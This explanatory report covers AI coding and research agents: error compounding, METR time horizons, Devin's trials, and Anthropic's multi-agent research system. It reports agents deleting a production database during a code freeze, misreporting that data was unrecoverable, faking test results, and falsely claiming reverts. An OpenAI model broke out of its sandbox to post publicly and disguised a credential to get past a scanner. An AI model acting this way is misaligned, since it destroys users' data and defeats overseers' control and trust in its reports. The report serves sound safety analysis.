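# Teams of AI agents on open-ended work: autonomous software engineers, research teams and their risks

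## What these systems are, and how small errors add up

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text) that other software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its current situation, chooses an action, uses a tool and receives the result. A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change the world outside the model, such as a terminal, a web browser, an email account or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent keeps going for minutes or days until it finishes, reaches a limit or is stopped.

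A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe organisations that already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. They expect agents from different organisations to interact more and more often. Some of these interactions go badly. In July 2026, for example, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

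### The agent loop

The usual loop comes from ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model alternates between written reasoning, an action and an observation of the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) finds that most agents today are built on the same pattern. The harness is the software around the model that turns its text into actions and returns the results to it. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. A scaffold adds particular tools, a memory or a planning module.

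Suppose a user files an issue in a project's code repository reporting that the export button writes dates in the wrong order. The harness gives the model the issue, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces a command that searches the repository for the date function, and the harness runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model then produces an edit to one line, followed by a command to run the project's tests. Two tests fail because an invoicing module relied on the old order. The model reads the failure messages, edits the invoicing module too and runs the tests again, and they pass. Finally, it opens a change request, a proposal to merge the edits, which a person can accept or reject.

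That is six turns of the loop. A larger job takes hundreds, and any of them can go wrong. The agent might edit a function with a similar name, misread a test message, or rewrite the test so that it passes. Researchers call this last error reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 benchmark and audit papers and found many errors of about this size, including invented tool names, arguments of the wrong type, and plausible values that a model made up instead of asking the user for missing ones. In long sessions, agents also reread files they had already processed and repeated calls that had already failed. Much of this evidence comes from older models, and the error rates have probably fallen since.

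### Three ways to combine agents

In the most common designed arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator divides the work among subagents. Each subagent runs its own loop and reports back. For the date problem, one subagent might find every place where the program writes a date while another drafts new tests. The orchestrator usually sees reports rather than everything the subagents did, so a confident report of a careless search looks much like a report of a thorough one.

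In a fixed pipeline, each agent has a role, and people choose the order in advance. For example, one agent writes a specification, the next writes code to it, a third tests the code, and a fourth reviews it. A mistake in the specification carries over into the later steps, and the tester may approve code that does the wrong thing because it matches the specification.

Peers in a shared workspace have no such order. Several agents read and change the same repository, forum, file store or machine, and each picks its next job from what it finds there. One agent's wrong note in a shared file can reach every agent that opens the file. This arrangement can also arise without anyone designing it, as when two agents that belong to strangers post on the same forum.

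Groups of agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as when two agents overwrite each other's edits. Conflict is a clash between agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between an agent and the agent that should be checking its work.

### Open-ended tasks and actions that last

An open-ended task is one whose steps, and often whose finished state, nobody has specified in advance. "Make the export feature better" is open-ended, while "Fix the date order" is nearly closed because a test can show whether the agent has done it. The difference matters for catching errors. In the example, the agent learned from tests that its first edit had broken something. Reid and colleagues make the same point about whole professions. Software suits agents unusually well because a program can check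 the output and mistakes surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to judge the result. In long-range planning, there is no known right answer to check against, and an early error affects every later step.

An agent's tools determine what its mistakes can affect. A tool set is broad if it allows actions that nobody listed beforehand. A single terminal with internet access qualifies, because it can run almost any program. A real-world action is one whose effects persist outside the model and its test environment, such as a payment, a sent email or a change to a live database.

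Some of these actions are reversible, meaning someone can restore the earlier state with modest effort. A typical example is an edit in a version-controlled repository. Publishing a password is irreversible, and so is sending an email once the recipient has read it. Whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances. If an agent deletes a database, the team can restore it from a tested backup, but without a backup the same command is a disaster. Timing also matters, since a team can easily undo a bad merge only until the faulty code has processed customers' records.

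### The arithmetic of compounding

Compounding is the growth of total error or harm as steps, agents and permissions are added. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability q, errors are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the task. The chance of success is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 500-step task succeeds less than 1% of the time.

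If each step has an error rate q, and the agent, a test or a colleague catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the chance of completing an n-step task becomes (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ. Repairing nine errors in ten lowers an error rate of one in a hundred to an effective one in a thousand. A hundred-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, and a five-hundred-step task about 61%. Making the underlying model's own error rate ten times lower would have the same effect, and recent progress seems to come partly from both. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growth in what agents can finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

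The model is crude and can either overstate or understate the risk of failure. Many steps in real work are dispensable, and a wrong search command wastes only a few seconds. But the error rate can also climb as a session lengthens. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that failure compounds non-linearly with task length, partly because the clutter of a long history makes agents lose track of the original objective. A high repair rate is also hard to sustain. They cite a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help, because an agent with several candidate solutions could not tell which one worked. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's own research staff have seen the same weakness, in that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.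 Repair also requires that the step can be undone, so noticing a minute later that an email went to the wrong person does not raise c.

### Independent and correlated failure

The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does harm that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Five or more would do harm on the same day roughly once in 300 days.

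Suppose instead that the agents fail together because they share a model, a set of instructions or an environment. This is called correlated failure. On 99 days in a hundred nothing happens, and on the remaining day all hundred agents do harm. The expected number of harmful acts is one per day in both cases, but correlated failures are harder to contain. When agents fail one at a time, an operator can plan to stop the failed agent, restore the file and let the other 99 carry on. When all hundred fail at once, no working agent is left to take over, and a monitor that runs on the same model may fail at the same time. Testing also gives less warning of correlated failure, because a hundred trial days would pass without an incident about 37% of the time.

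Real agents fall between these extremes, and there is evidence that copies of one model fall noticeably short of independence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, runs each agent six times on every task in its test suite. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed on every run for another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a separate coin toss, all six would have failed on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of this clustering occurs because some tasks are harder than others. Whatever the cause, someone relying on a second copy to catch what the first one missed would have gained nothing from even five more copies on the third of tasks where every run failed.

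When agents read one another's work, a failure that starts with one agent can also spread to others. Neither calculation above covers that case. How far the failure spreads depends on how the agents are arranged and on who checks whose output.

### Time horizons

It is hard to count the steps in a real task or measure the error rate of each, so METR uses a coarser measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To set each task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on the tasks, checks the runs for reward hacking, and fits an S-shaped curve to success against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

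A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times used for comparison are also based on newcomers, such as a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often need less time.

Time horizons have grown steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and put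 the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Those numbers are second-hand and deserve some caution. Models did less well on the update's tests of judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

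The individual time horizons are less certain than the trend. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that by early 2026 the best models were solving nearly every task in the suite. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for many of the longest tasks were guessed rather than measured. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

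A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks they are so contrived that the graph shows almost nothing about it. METR's own list of differences gives him some support: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. "Almost nothing" goes too far for a measure that has tracked several years of visible progress in coding. But the list matters for groups of agents in particular, because the horizons describe an agent working alone, mostly on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

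### From half the time to most of the time

METR publishes an 80% horizon as well as the better-known 50% horizon, and the ratio between them is evidence about how agents fail. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour of task length, it completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt). The 50% horizon is then (ln 2)/λ, or 0.693/λ, and the 80% horizon is (ln 1.25)/λ, or 0.223/λ. The 80% horizon is therefore 32% of the 50% horizon for any value of λ.

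METR's figures for GPT-5, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), are lower than that. So are its figures for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both pairs of figures come from METR's older task suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reads an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview off METR's chart.

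| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | – | 32% | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 25% | Metavert; Naam |

The most likely reason is the clustering described above. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are beyond an agent, and that it fails on the rest at a constant rate. Its success rate then starts at 85% even on the shortest tasks and soon drops below 80% as tasks get longer, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon falls to about 11%. The two horizons can also grow at different rates for a while. In the table, the 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon gained two minutes.

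Time horizons are even shorter outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about 9 minutes from similar data at Google. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. He puts the whole gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, so the difference in speed between newcomers and experts cannot explain all of it.

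The 50% horizon is a poor guide for unattended work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not address reliability at all. METR replies in effect that the 50% and 80% trends run nearly parallel and that it expects the same at higher levels, though measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If that is right, agents will become reliable at tasks of a given length, but later than the 50% horizon suggests. A fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. The wait for 99% is longer, because even under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes, and the pairs in the table suggest that the true figure is lower.

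How much unreliability a deployer can tolerate depends on how much harm a failure does. Someone who reviews every change request and discards the bad ones can sensibly give agents tasks at the 50% horizon, where they fail half the time, because a failed run wastes only some computing time and a little attention. But if agents do five tasks in a row with an 80% chance of success on each, and nobody checks the work in between, all five succeed only about a third of the time. If one of those tasks includes an irreversible action, a review at the end comes too late to prevent it.

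## Devin and the single autonomous software engineer

Devin is an agent that writes software, sold by the American startup Cognition, which announced it in March 2024. GPT-4 was then among the strongest models available and had a time horizon of about four minutes, but in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), described an agent that could plan and carry out engineering work involving thousands of decisions. This was a large claim because errors compound over long tasks. To complete even a thousand-step task half the time, an agent must make uncorrected errors less than once in about 1,400 steps.

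### What Cognition announced

Devin had a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. The user described a task in a chat window, and Devin drew up a plan and worked through it, reporting its progress and accepting corrections along the way. Wu said it could also recall relevant context at every step and fix its own mistakes.

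One run from Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) illustrates the loop. A bug report for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, suggested a line of code that used a variable not yet defined. Devin inserted the line verbatim. It then added the bug report's test code to a test file, ran the tests, read the error and corrected the line.

That bug came from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problem reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that fixed it. An agent receives the report and the repository as it stood at the time, and succeeds if the project's tests pass after its edits. Cognition ran Devin on a random quarter of the collection, 570 problems, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Devin solved 79 of them, or 13.86%. The best earlier results were 1.96% for a model given files chosen by a search program and 4.80% for a model given the files that needed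 editing.

Sampling error on the random subset of 570 problems is about three percentage points either way, far too little to close the gap between Devin and the earlier systems. Cognition also removed later versions of the code from the repository, restored any test files that Devin had altered, and inspected the successful runs for copied answers. However, the earlier systems were models that wrote an edit without exploring the repository or running anything, and Cognition acknowledged that neither of their scores was strictly comparable with an agent's. Some of Devin's lead therefore came from working in a loop, in which it could explore the repository, run code and act on the results. Devin took more than ten minutes on 72% of its successful runs, and when Cognition gave it the final tests along with the problem, it solved 23% of a sample of 100.

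Devin often failed by leaving a job incomplete. In sympy, an algebra program, it edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator where four needed changing. Asked to add an option to every dataset in scikit-learn, it missed two. A reviewer working quickly could easily have overlooked both errors, because the edits Devin did make looked reasonable.

A video of Devin attracted more argument than the benchmark result. Wu wrote that Devin could complete real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, and the video showed it running a computer vision model for a customer. Cognition also said that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies, in a launch statement quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*. About a month later, 80 Level's *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying* covered a rebuttal from the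 YouTube channel Internet of Bugs.

Carl Brown, the software developer behind the rebuttal, objected that the customer had asked for instructions for running the model on a cloud server, not code. The repository already contained instructions that worked after a one-line change. Some of the bugs that Devin fixed on screen were in files it had created itself. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin worked on it for six hours and failed. The difference in speed is his weakest point, since a customer loses little when an agent works unattended for six hours. His other points are harder to answer, because a video of an agent fixing its own unnecessary work doesn't show that it can do what a customer asked for. Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared.

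### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

The most detailed independent trial of Devin came in January 2025 from a team at Answer.AI, a company that regularly experiments with AI tools for developers. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that, of the 20 real tasks the team gave Devin over a month, three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Its appendix lists every task.

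| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would succeed at. In the table, Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, but this is weak evidence of a pattern, because three successes scattered at random over 20 tasks would all fall outside those nine about one time in seven.

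In one successful task, Devin wrote a script that copied data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet. The task took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time, and Devin also guided the user through the menus needed to set up access. Devin also succeeded when a team member asked it, from his phone, for a small program to check claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn.

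Devin's failures took a long time and were hard to recognise. When asked to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features the service lacked. When asked for a colour theme, it produced a page that looked right, but a team member who tried to modify the theme discovered that it had no effect and that the colours were the defaults. In a security review of fewer than 700 lines of code, it found some real weaknesses and reported others that did not exist. One person spent several hours trying to rescue a feature, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

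The main drawback is the time spent on those rescue attempts, which a success rate doesn't include. Flath described a first result that looked close enough to be worth adjusting, but it needed so many adjustments that starting from scratch would have been quicker. The team went back to tools such as Cursor, a code editor in which a developer directs the model in small steps and can correct it early.

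An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had a similar first experience. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024) spent $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin fully completed only the simplest and partially completed one other. Four months later, Liquid AI was still subscribing. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) had learned to split large functions into smaller ones that Devin could test separately, and to expect it to do 30–50% of the work. ITPro found similar advice on Cognition's own website, where the company suggested starting with small tasks that the user already knows how to do and telling Devin how to check its work.

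### Devin and its rivals in late 2026

The 2025 failure rate is too old to indicate Devin's present one, because the best models' time horizons have grown more than twentyfold since the end of 2024. Cognition now publishes figures on sales and use, but no independent trial as detailed as Answer.AI's accompanies them.

Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $492 million in May and almost $900 million in September. By December it was more than $1.4 billion, and customers were merging 95% more of Devin's change requests each day than in September, according to Cognition (2026). Annualised revenue usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve, but Exame's *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses* (2026) notes that Cognition has not explained its method. Exame also relays a report that the company could spend $800 million more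 than it takes in during 2026.

Cognition names Nvidia, Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz, NASA and the US Navy among its customers. It reports that Citi has deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers and saved 30% of its spending on technology vendors. These figures come from the company that sells Devin, and none of them is a success rate. A merged change request means that someone accepted the work, but the number of merged requests would also rise if Devin split its work into smaller changes or if reviewers became less strict. That number also leaves out the requests that reviewers rejected and the faults that appeared after merging.

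Devin's work has become more open-ended. It can now start a job when an event occurs in a chat channel, code repository or issue tracker, so nobody has to open a conversation for each task. With Devin Bots, a customer gives an agent ongoing responsibility for an area. Cognition's examples are jobs with no end point, such as keeping an Android app matched to its iPhone version, turning every bug report into a fix, and ensuring that 99% of requests to a service finish within 150 milliseconds. About a fifth of Devin's sessions involve security work. Cognition argued in 2025 against dividing one job among several agents, but it now also talks about engineers delegating to swarms of them. Other companies have tried using fleets of coding agents on a single program.

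Devin's main rivals are Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Evidence of their everyday value comes mostly from users' impressions. Newport surveyed more than 300 developers for *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* and quotes a senior engineer, who works only through Claude Code, as guessing that a week's task now takes two days. Such guesses deserve caution because developers rarely do the same task both with and without these tools.

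People still approve the work at several points. According to Exame, Devin carries out a task in an isolated environment and returns the result for review. The main decision is then whether to merge it. Claude Code and Codex can also ask the user before individual actions, though users can switch these prompts off. With event-triggered jobs, a person approves a rule once instead of each task. Review at the merge covers the code but not the agent's other actions, such as renting a server, sending a password to an outside service or running a command on a live database.

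### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application on Replit, a platform that provides an agent to write applications and also hosts them. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the production database, which held the application's live data. Lemkin said the database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

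After the deletion, the agent admitted what it had done but told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he would have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. He had also caught it filling the application with invented people and misreporting test results. In one widely repeated message, the agent said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. There is little reason to accept this as the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation much as it produces any other text.

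Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating the development database, where the agent works, from the production database. Masad also promised to make it easier to restore backups and to add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

The case combines failures that have different remedies. Misreading empty query results as a fault to repair would be an error of competence, which better models and tests make rarer. The agent's ability to wipe live data while building a program was an excess permission, which the platform could remove without improving the model. By acting during the freeze, the agent disregarded an instruction. Lemkin's freeze was only text that the model read, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's separation of databases addresses the excess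 permission. An agent can still ignore a freeze, but it now damages a copy instead of live data.

### 547 failures in ordinary use

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines how common such incidents are and what form they take. It draws on 16,586 issues that users filed in the GitHub repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, and looks for harm during ordinary work, when nobody was attacking the agent. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, reducing the pool to 789. Three people read those, discarded set-up problems, feature requests and harmless bugs, and confirmed 547. In checks on 30 and 39 issues, the two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author.

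One incident could receive several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Failure | Meaning | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignoring an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | Getting around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the project's state or earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
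| Deception | Claiming an action without evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposing passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" to describe a pattern in the output and make no claim about a model's intent. They rated 326 of the incidents, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. Of all the incidents, 411 broke or degraded systems, 170 caused users to lose data, and 48 caused a financial loss.

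These counts are not failure rates, because the study did not count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to file an issue when they lose a database than when they lose ten minutes. Many of the incidents involved Claude Code because it is popular and its users file many issues. Fixing bugs and configuring systems account for more than 65% of incidents, but developers may simply use agents for those jobs most often. The severity figures are somewhat more informative because they compare failures with other failures. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and configuration were high or critical in severity, compared with less than half of those in documentation and optimisation.

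A single incident can involve problems with an agent's competence, permissions and instructions. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. Without checking the size of the data or the prices, the agent chose a large commercial database at $375 a month and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The agent chose poorly, but no instruction forbade the expensive option, and a spending cap would have reduced the loss.

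Another agent was investigating an authorization error. It searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a configuration file and used them in a request that exposed them in an outside service's logs. This was a competent way to get past the error, but the agent gave credentials no special treatment and had access to files that the job did not require.

A third developer, patching a live web service with Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had reverted the change. It also added a library without checking that the service could run it, and the service crashed. The developer spent hours on repairs. The instruction was easy for a reviewer to check because any altered line violated it, and a program that compared the files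 could have blocked the configuration change before it reached the live service.

The causes Al Hasan and Biswas assign are less certain than their counts. Their leading cause, a failure to give instructions enough priority, covers 244 incidents and nearly restates that the agent ignored an instruction. They attribute it to the way models distribute attention over a long text, but public issue reports rarely include a record of the agent's run that could confirm this. Some of their evidence comes from agents' own accounts of their errors, which have the same weakness as the Replit agent's report of panic. They examined 15 incidents more closely and traced nine to the model and six to the software around it.

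Their recommendations are better supported because they do not depend on knowing why a model fails. An agent should inspect the current state of a project before it makes a high-impact change. Its permissions should vary with the task, and sensitive operations should require a restore point and human approval first. When an agent reports that it has finished, it should include the command output or list of changes that proves it. That evidence would have immediately exposed the false report of a revert.

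Labels for contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, possibly because models could by then read longer histories. The total number of labels stayed high over those months, which suggests that a growing share of violations had other causes.

### Posting to GitHub against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in some detail one such violation by a more recent model, a general-purpose one built to work alone for very long periods. Two months before the report, the company had credited the model with disproving a conjecture in geometry. Employees were using it internally under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much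 the small model changes at each step.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which tell participants to submit results as a pull request to a public GitHub repository. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so the model searched for a weakness, found one after about an hour and opened the pull request. Earlier models given the same task had failed to find a way out and gave up on that part.

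Conflicting instructions partly explain this, and a person might have hesitated over them too. But the operator's instruction was explicit, and the blocked connection was a second sign that OpenAI did not want the model to post outside. Excess permission doesn't explain it, at least in the sense that applied at Replit, because the model obtained access that OpenAI had not granted. A lack of skill doesn't explain it either. More capability made the outcome worse, since the weaker models stopped at the same barrier.

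OpenAI quickly closed the request, which an agent had posted without authorisation, but other participants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. In this case the result was a faster training method, but a leaked password or a harmful program would have been just as hard to withdraw.

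In a second episode, the model noticed that other systems' successful solutions to its problem were private, and it tried to retrieve them from the software that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and stated in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get around the scanner. Forgetting cannot explain this episode, because the model had recognised the control and deliberately worked around it.

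OpenAI paused internal use and changed both the model and its supervision. It found that its models' recall of instructions worsened over long runs, and trained the new model to retain them. It also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because several individually acceptable steps can add up to something the user would have refused. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to decide whether to continue, which restores human approval during long runs, but only when the monitor flags a problem.

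OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gives no numbers. In one of the misses, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. That miss was of low severity partly by luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

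## A multi-agent research assistant, and when more agents help

Anthropic's Research feature answers a question by having several Claude agents search the web and the user's connected files at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design and its early faults. It appeared on 13 June 2025, a day after Cognition advised developers not to build multi-agent systems. The two companies' positions were closer than this suggests, and later experiments have tested parts of both.

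### One query through the system

In one of Anthropic's tests, the system must find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 index. An orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, receives the question, works out an approach and saves its plan to an external memory. It saves the plan because its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, is limited. The limit here is 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The system cuts off text beyond that, so an unsaved plan could be lost.

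The lead agent then starts subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, judges the results, looks for what is still missing and returns a condensed finding. It has its own context window, so it can read far more than it passes on. The lead agent waits for the whole batch to finish. While it waits, it cannot redirect a subagent that is pursuing the wrong thing, and one slow search can delay the whole round. The lead agent then combines the findings and either finishes the research or starts another round.

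Finally, a citation agent finds the passages in the documents that support the report's claims. This ties claims to sources, but it doesn't establish that the sources are right. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the system consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which it says helped.

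### The gain and its price

A team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. On the board members question, the team found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and did not find them.

Anthropic published only the relative gain, not the underlying scores, and did not say whether the two systems had equal budgets. The budgets probably differed, because Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

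Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use so many tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic argues that a team's separate context windows let the system use more tokens on a job too large for one window. That is plausible for a question that involves dozens of companies. But the 90.2% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work and how much came from doing several times as much reading.

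Early versions also wasted much of the extra capacity. Some agents started 50 subagents for a simple question, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources, or distracted one another with updates. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

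Anthropic fixed these faults mainly by rewriting the instructions. The lead agent must now give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also has rules for matching effort to the task. Finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison takes two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research takes more than ten subagents. Running subagents and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%, which may justify the cost for a user in a hurry, even if a single agent could eventually do as well.

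### Cognition's objection and its partial retreat

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued against such systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He imagines an orchestrator that divides the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird among subagents. One misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

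Giving both subagents the full request and the orchestrator's history would prevent some misunderstandings, but the bird and the background might still have different visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing. Yan attributed this to the implicit decisions that actions carry. An agent writing code also makes choices about style and unusual inputs that nobody specified, and parallel agents can choose differently. He recommended a single agent working in one continuous thread, with another model condensing the history when it grows too long, though he admitted that the condensing is hard to get right.

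The objection is strongest for agents that write. When two subagents write code based on different assumptions, someone has to redo part of it, whereas if they return research findings, the lead agent can notice the mismatch and order another search. Anthropic accepted much of this because it thought most coding had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. The problem also occurs in research, where the subagents that looked into different chip shortages had made the kind of hidden decision Yan describes.

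Yan still held the same position in September 2025, when jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) relayed his argument that dividing a task is like a game of telephone, in which information gets lost at each handover. His position had changed by April 2026. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes several kinds of team that Cognition now uses, in most of which a single agent does the writing while others advise or criticize.

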